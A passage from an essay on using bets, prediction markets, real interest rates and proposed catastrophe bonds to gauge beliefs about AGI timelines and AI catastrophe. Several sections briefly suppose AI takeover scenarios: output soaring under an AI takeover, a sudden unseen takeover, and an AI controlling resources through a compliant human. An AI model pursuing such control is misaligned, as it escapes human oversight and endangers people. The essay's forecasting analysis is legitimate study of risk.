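| 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| 2033 | 90% | 60% |
| 2040 | 99% | 70% |

Somebody offers Ines and Jonas a bet that would win them $3 for every $1 staked if AGI arrives by the end of 2028. They need a 25% chance to break even, so Jonas should accept and Ines should refuse. If they instead have to risk $3 to win $1 on AGI arriving by the end of 2033, they need a 75% chance, so Ines should accept and Jonas should refuse. They could make both bets against each other even though they have the same median.

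Grilo's earlier proposal had this problem. Kokotajlo's median date for humanity using 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 was 2031. Grilo assumed a constant growth rate, which implied 31.6 times as much energy by 2027, and proposed an even-money bet on that figure. Kokotajlo replied that he expected almost all the growth to come after superintelligence, and that his median for 2027 was probably the same as Grilo's.

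You can also infer less about the bettors from the odds of a bet than it seems. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, agreed on ten tasks, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if it can't, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

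Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus could reasonably accept the bet whether he put Brundage's chance at 5% or 85%, and the announcement warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their full sums whoever wins, so the bet decides who picks the charities.

### Seven milestones, two deadlines

In April 2022, Barnett was betting against rapid progress. He and Tamay Besiroglu were responding to an online post that saw a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by a deadline. Barnett later reviewed his choices:

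| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| One training run costing $1 billion or using over 10^30 operations | Easily reached if computing power kept doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
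| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than he had been told |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a good choice |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further in a lifetime |

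They offered even money for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 to win $500 on the first deadline, a bet that breaks even at a 50% chance of winning. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the second, which breaks even at 75%.

A critic pointed out that someone who believed the original post's 30% had no reason to accept either bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so that person should put their probability well above 30%. This is fair, but it means that refusing the bets wouldn't have shown that the person doubted the 30%.

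Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but it was favourable to him if his chance of winning was above 25%, because he stood to gain $1,500 and lose $500. At a 40% chance, for example, his expected profit would be 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500, or $300.

Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded in December, and both men paid. The 2026 bet ended more than two years early, before anyone had established that two milestones had been reached. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in each of its 57 subjects. By then Barnett was fairly sure he would lose, and he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. AI systems later reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the robot or car milestones, so he and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet anyway.

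They had written detailed rules for disputes. If they couldn't agree whether a robot described in a paper qualified, for instance, they would email the paper's first author. Other events would have been harder to judge. One reader wanted to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the reader who suggested the clause wasn't sure.

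In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Besiroglu had also outlined a way to bet on distant questions without waiting for them to resolve. He and Barnett offered to use it here, as a series of two-year contracts.

None of the seven milestones involves harm to anyone. One reader argued that Barnett, having lost so early, should accept the post's dates of 2025 to 2029. Barnett disagreed because he saw a large gap between good test scores and AI that changes the world. His median for AI radically transforming human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, but this was still far from the post's view.

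Whether the reader was right depends on how likely the milestones were if the post was wrong. Suppose the chance of reaching at least two of them by 2026 was 95% if the post was right and 70% if it was wrong. Reaching at least two would then multiply the odds that the post was right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which would raise a 30% probability to only 37%.

AI's gold medal at the International Math Olympiad shows how much the timing of a surprise matters. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Paul Christiano had put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. The win in July 2025 at least doubled the odds on Yudkowsky's view of AI progress relative to Christiano's. Yet Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about AI's abilities, because the five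 problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve. Both can be true because much of the surprise had come before the competition.

### World output by 2044

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but he doesn't know whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky can win either way. Caplan pays him $5,000 if world output is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in at least one year by the end of 2044. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

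Karnofsky breaks even at a one-in-six chance of winning, or about 17%. If he thought money would be worth half as much to him in the futures where he wins, he would need a 29% chance to break even.

A catastrophe in the 2040s would have to be very severe to cut output to half its 2024 level. If the economy grows 3% a year until then, output in 2044 will be about 1.8 times its 2024 level, and would have to fall by 72% for Karnofsky to win because of a catastrophe. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might easily reduce output by less than that. Karnofsky could also win during an AI takeover that made output soar, because Caplan has agreed to count goods that AI systems make for their own purposes, even in outer space. A win for Karnofsky would therefore not show whether things had gone well or badly.

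If either man dies before the bet resolves, nobody pays, although substitute judges will still name a winner. The one-in-six figure therefore applies only if both men live until the bet resolves, so it doesn't measure the chance of extinction.

Caplan is the judge, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output passed either threshold. That wording favours Karnofsky, but he has to trust Caplan to apply it even when doing so means Caplan loses.

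### Unemployment in 2027

The third bet began in the comments on Remmelt and Marcus's *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Grilo's median for average US unemployment in 2027 was about 4%, and the superforecaster David Manheim's was above 6%. They could have bet at even money on whether unemployment would exceed a figure between the two, but Manheim suggested betting on whether it would exceed 8%, at suitable odds. Their medians alone are not enough to work out those odds.

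Grilo (2025) gives the final terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*. If the average of the monthly rates for 2027 is above 8%, Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one Grilo chooses. Manheim breaks even if the chance of an average above 8% is one in three.

Manheim thought the bet was close to fair, and made it mostly to put his pessimism on record. He also said money would be worth more to him if he was right, so the correction for the value of money, which led Kokotajlo to refuse, favours Manheim. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to him when he wins, he needs only a 25% chance of winning. One reader objected that people should bet when they expect a large profit, because others learn less from bets at nearly neutral odds.

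Unemployment is a poor proxy for an AI catastrophe. Manheim expected it to rise partly because of AI and partly because of US economic policy and the risk of a recession. He could win the bet without AI replacing many workers, or lose it even if AI became very dangerous while most people kept their jobs.

So far the figures favour Grilo. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If it stays at 4.0% in December and then rises by the same amount every month, it would have to pass 11% by the following December for the 2027 average to exceed 8%.

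The two men disagreed slightly about what to do if the official data became unreliable. Grilo would normally use whatever the government published, while Manheim would choose an arbiter or cancel the bet if officials halted data collection for political reasons. The Bureau has no unemployment figure for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting the data.

### Choosing a proxy

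A proxy that is easy to check may not match what the bettors disagree about. Remmelt bet $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is a trader, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt thought investors would probably pull out while many customers went on paying for AI. But the two couldn't agree on a measure of investment that other events, such as a change in interest rates, wouldn't distort. They settled on revenue, and defined a crash as at least two of these:

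- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter.

Remmelt could therefore fail to win even if the crash he expected happened. The bet was favourable to him only if his chance of winning was above one in six. He first put that chance at about one in four, but later lowered it to one in eight.

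The proxy in the August 2026 bet on US growth matches the disagreement more closely, because the disagreement is about growth itself. The terms in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* require output per person to rise at least 15% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. They count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even, and if he wins, his $40,000 will go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) judged both sides sincere but favoured the economist Benjamin Moll, who is betting against rapid growth.

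This bet wouldn't measure catastrophe well either. If a disaster killed 14% of Americans and machines kept total output unchanged, output per person would rise by 16%, and the optimists about growth would win. If the disaster also wrecked the economy, they would probably lose.

People who want to bet on AI danger could use the Forecasting Research Institute's major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage). Most bettors would survive it, and money would probably keep its value. Someone who accepted the LEAP experts' implied 16% chance of such an event by 2031 should bet on it only if a win would bring at least $5.25 in profit per dollar staked. The bettors would still need a judge to decide whether AI had caused the harm. If the event led governments to adopt protective rules, the winner might have reason to lower her forecast of a larger catastrophe.

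## Do markets put a price on an AI catastrophe?

Unlike a private bet, which shows what terms two people would accept, a prediction market combines the views of many traders. Its prices are often good forecasts of elections. A Yes share pays $1 if an event happens, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. If Yes shares in a candidate's victory cost 30 cents, anyone who thinks she has a 40% chance of winning can expect to profit by buying them, and their buying pushes the price up.

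### Why extinction prices aren't probabilities

The price of a bet on "AI wipes out humanity before 2030" doesn't show how likely traders think extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct Yes. A trader who buys No can collect, but she has to wait. Suppose she buys at the end of 2026 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over three years 89 cents would grow to $1, so she shouldn't pay more than 89 cents for a No share. Traders therefore gain nothing by pushing the price of Yes below 11 cents, even if they all think extinction is impossible. A trader who saw a 50% chance of extinction would also pay up to 89 cents for No, because if everyone died she would lose the No share and the other investment alike.

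Markets with later deadlines tie up traders' money for longer. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of markets on the site Manifold, showed a price of 14% in June 2026 for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. At that price, a No share costs 86 cents and returns about 0.2% a year. One of Manifold's founders conceded in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that long-running markets can be inaccurate because locking up money for ten years isn't worthwhile, and mentioned loans to traders as a possible fix. Loans would free the money, but nobody would be alive to collect on a correct Yes bet.

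Manifold's traders mostly use play money, called mana, so a worried person can buy Yes to make a point without risking real money. A reader of Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls", and the forum user Scrooge McDuck also compares them to opinion polls. The 14% is about seven times the probability that Metaculus users, who forecast without trading, gave in October 2025 for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

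The prices can contradict each other. A commenter on Manifold noticed that traders had priced extinction from any cause before 2030 below extinction from AI alone. Traders would normally close such a gap quickly by buying Yes on extinction from any cause and No on extinction from AI. If the Yes share costs 3 cents and the No share costs 95 cents, the pair costs 98 cents and always pays at least $1. But the Yes share pays only when everyone is dead, so a trader does better buying only the No share.

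### Markets that can pay

Most traders would survive a smaller disaster. In February 2026, the prices on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* added up to a 3% chance before 2030, 36% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The market had only eight traders, so these figures are very weak evidence.

Part of the payment problem remains for larger disasters. In March 2025, Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%, with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that in most futures where this happens, AI kills everyone. The market could pay yes bets only if AI killed half a billion people and Manifold kept running.

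An operator can also cancel a market before its deadline and pay each share at the latest price. If the operator of a 2030 market promises to do this at the end of 2028, someone can buy Yes at 5 cents and collect 8 cents if frightening news has raised the price by then. Worried people then have a reason to buy, because they can be paid before a catastrophe happens. But they are betting on what other traders will think in 2028, so, as with reciprocal scoring, a price can hold just because everyone expects it to, whatever the real risk. Traders with many Yes shares could also push the price up in the last hour, though the operator could make this harder by choosing the closing date at random.

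Other markets are explicitly about opinion. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* gave a 69% chance that the median answer in the next AI Impacts survey would be above 5%. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* pays according to what experts in 2100 say the right estimate would have been in 2023. Its price was 38%, but those experts will know that humanity survived, and the 17 traders have little reason to care about mana in 2100.

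### The interest-rate argument

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term interest rates instead. Someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save, and someone who expects to be far richer soon has little reason either. If many people expected extinction or explosive growth, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher rates. The argument concerns real rates, meaning interest after inflation. In its simplest form,

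r = ρ + h + σg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ is time preference, or how much people prefer spending now to spending a year later.
- h is the yearly chance of death, here from human extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- σ measures how strongly people want to keep their spending even over time.

Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 1.8%. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2.8%. A 2% yearly risk raises it to 4.8%. At the old rate, a lender would get back $102.80 on a $100 loan, but with only a 98% chance of being alive to spend it, so the loan is worth $100.74 to her on average. She needs about $104.90 to be as well off as before. (The formula is an approximation, so it gives ten cents less.)

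A 2% yearly risk is a grim forecast, since it amounts to a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years. Most forecasts would barely change the rate. Even if the LEAP experts' forecasts for rapid AI progress were about extinction, they would add only about 0.2 percentage points to it between 2031 and 2050.

Those forecasts are about the death of a tenth of humanity, and fear of that could lower real interest rates instead of raising them. Survivors of a disaster need savings, so people who fear one may save more. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that economists expect disasters short of extinction to lower real rates for this reason.

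### What their model predicts

Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it causes extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The table shows how much this would add to the 30-year real rate, compared with a world where nobody expects such AI:

| Chance of transformative AI, seen from early 2023 | Added to the 30-year real rate |
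|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets firmly rejected transformative AI within ten years.

However, the model is almost no use for estimating the risk of catastrophe. With a 45% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043, raising the risk that it causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The simple formula has the same limitation, because a real rate of 4.8% could mean a 2% extinction risk and 1.8% growth, or no risk and 3.8% growth. At best, real rates indicate how soon investors expect AI to transform the world.

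Share prices may not show whether investors expect extinction or growth. Extinction would make shares worthless, but good news about growth could also lower share prices. Growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits.

### Evidence from the past

Chow and colleagues compared real yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The data start in 1985 at the earliest and the growth periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on the graph. In the academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they added forecasts for 89 countries and again found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

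There appear to be essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates. The nearest evidence comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but their subjects faced a known medical risk, not a disputed forecast about AI.

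### Where rates stand in 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since the argument appeared. According to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), 30-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. Their record yield is 4.40%, set between 1998 and 2001. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports the yield at an auction on 20 August.

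That is about 1.4 points above the level at the end of 2022. If AI explained the whole rise, the model would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within 20 years. But Tipswatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to inflation. The yield on ordinary 30-year bonds, which don't compensate for inflation, also rose, passing 5.61% on 29 September, the highest since 2002. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) cites worries about inflation and heavy borrowing by companies.

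Halperin was not persuaded that market expectations had changed. In March 2026, he said in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the real yield, then 2.75%, was still within historical norms. He thought interest rates could be used to rule out 30% growth in the near future, but not easily to distinguish 5% growth from 3%.

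### Bond yields when new models come out

Looking at the days around AI news removes some of the other influences on rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, if each release made investors expect growth or extinction sooner, long-term yields should have risen.

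Bond yields fell around the AI releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates in the same years, and found that chance was an unlikely explanation, especially over the shorter of their two time windows. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier, with no clear change around the other 13.

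Under a standard model, the average release lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second interpretation implies that the estimate fell by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9%, which is hard to reconcile with a real interest rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

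Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extinction fears alone could explain the falls. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so a change in its chance should move their prices in the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

Economists have offered several other explanations, including inequality. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but pushes the safe interest rate close to zero. In such a model, the gains can go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), modelled households competing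 to own AI capital, which raised one-year rates to 10–16%. Whether a model predicts that AI will raise or lower rates depends on what it assumes about who benefits.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the usual explanation for falling yields, that investors now expect slower growth, may be incomplete. They argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the model releases. Andrews and Farboodi also report that Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. None of these explanations is generally accepted, so we can't infer from a fall in yields after a model release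 whether investors think AI has become safer.

### Can believers move the market?

Perhaps rates are low because few investors have thought about extinction. Chow and colleagues suggest a crude model in which market prices reflect the average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people who own 5% of the wealth think the yearly risk of extinction is 10% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average is 0.5%, which would be hard to detect.

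They reply that believers could make a fortune. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value. The percentage loss is roughly a bond's "duration" (a measure of how long investors wait for their money) multiplied by the rise in rates. If real rates rose three points, a fund with a duration of 20 years would fall by about 60%, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. Chow and colleagues estimated that around $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone, and they doubt that professional investors would pass up so much money.

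By the same rule, someone who took their bet would have earned about 28%, before costs, from the 1.4-point rise since 2022. The rise probably had other causes, so this gain doesn't show that anyone's AI forecast was right.

Nobody can spend trading profits after extinction, but this matters less for bonds than for prediction markets. A trader who bets on rising interest rates only needs other investors to become frightened while she is still alive. The blog Strange Loop Canon points out that she could run out of money before they do. Its author at first doubted Yudkowsky's view that such bets are impossible, but came to accept it for a takeover so sudden that nobody sees it coming. In that case, only borrowing to spend now would help.

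AI companies' borrowing also raises interest rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Halperin thinks demand for money to fund this spending is probably pushing up rates already. He treats this as working in the same direction as expected growth, which is reasonable when testing for AI's economic impact. But it is another reason that a high rate may reflect optimism about AI rather than fear of extinction.

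### Catastrophe bonds

A contract specifically for AI disasters would avoid some of this ambiguity. Investors already buy catastrophe bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, and an AI developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of that money would go towards the damage, and the investors would lose it.

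Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. Because the risk is so uncertain, they expect investors to demand an extra return of four to six times that loss, for a total return of 10–14% a year. Someone who read that total as the probability of a disaster would overestimate it by a factor of five to seven.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover. That is at most 0.5% of the $100 billion in damage that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to define a major harm event, so the bonds would cover accidents far smaller than the catastrophes in most forecasts.

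AI catastrophe bonds are still only a proposal, for several reasons. Hurricane bonds rely on long records of past storms, but AI has no comparable record of losses. A serious AI disaster would probably also make technology shares crash, so investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Reti and Weil want safer companies to pay less, but there is no independent index of company safety yet to set the price.

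It is also hard to specify what triggers the payout. Waiting for a court to assign blame could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of resources above some limit, would be quicker to establish. But a reader of AI Frontiers asked what would happen if a human who did whatever the AI wanted held the resources in their own name. Paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids the need to blame one company, but it gives each company less reason to be careful.

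Reti and Weil suggest that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, it would be a sign that the risk was higher than companies or regulators had assumed. But a refusal might equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose similar bonds but limit them to unpredictable behaviour by present-day AI, excluding existential risks.

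No bond could compensate anyone for extinction, so Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments insure AI developers and charge them compulsory fees that rise with the risk they create. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The price of the risk would therefore come from another expert survey, not from a market.
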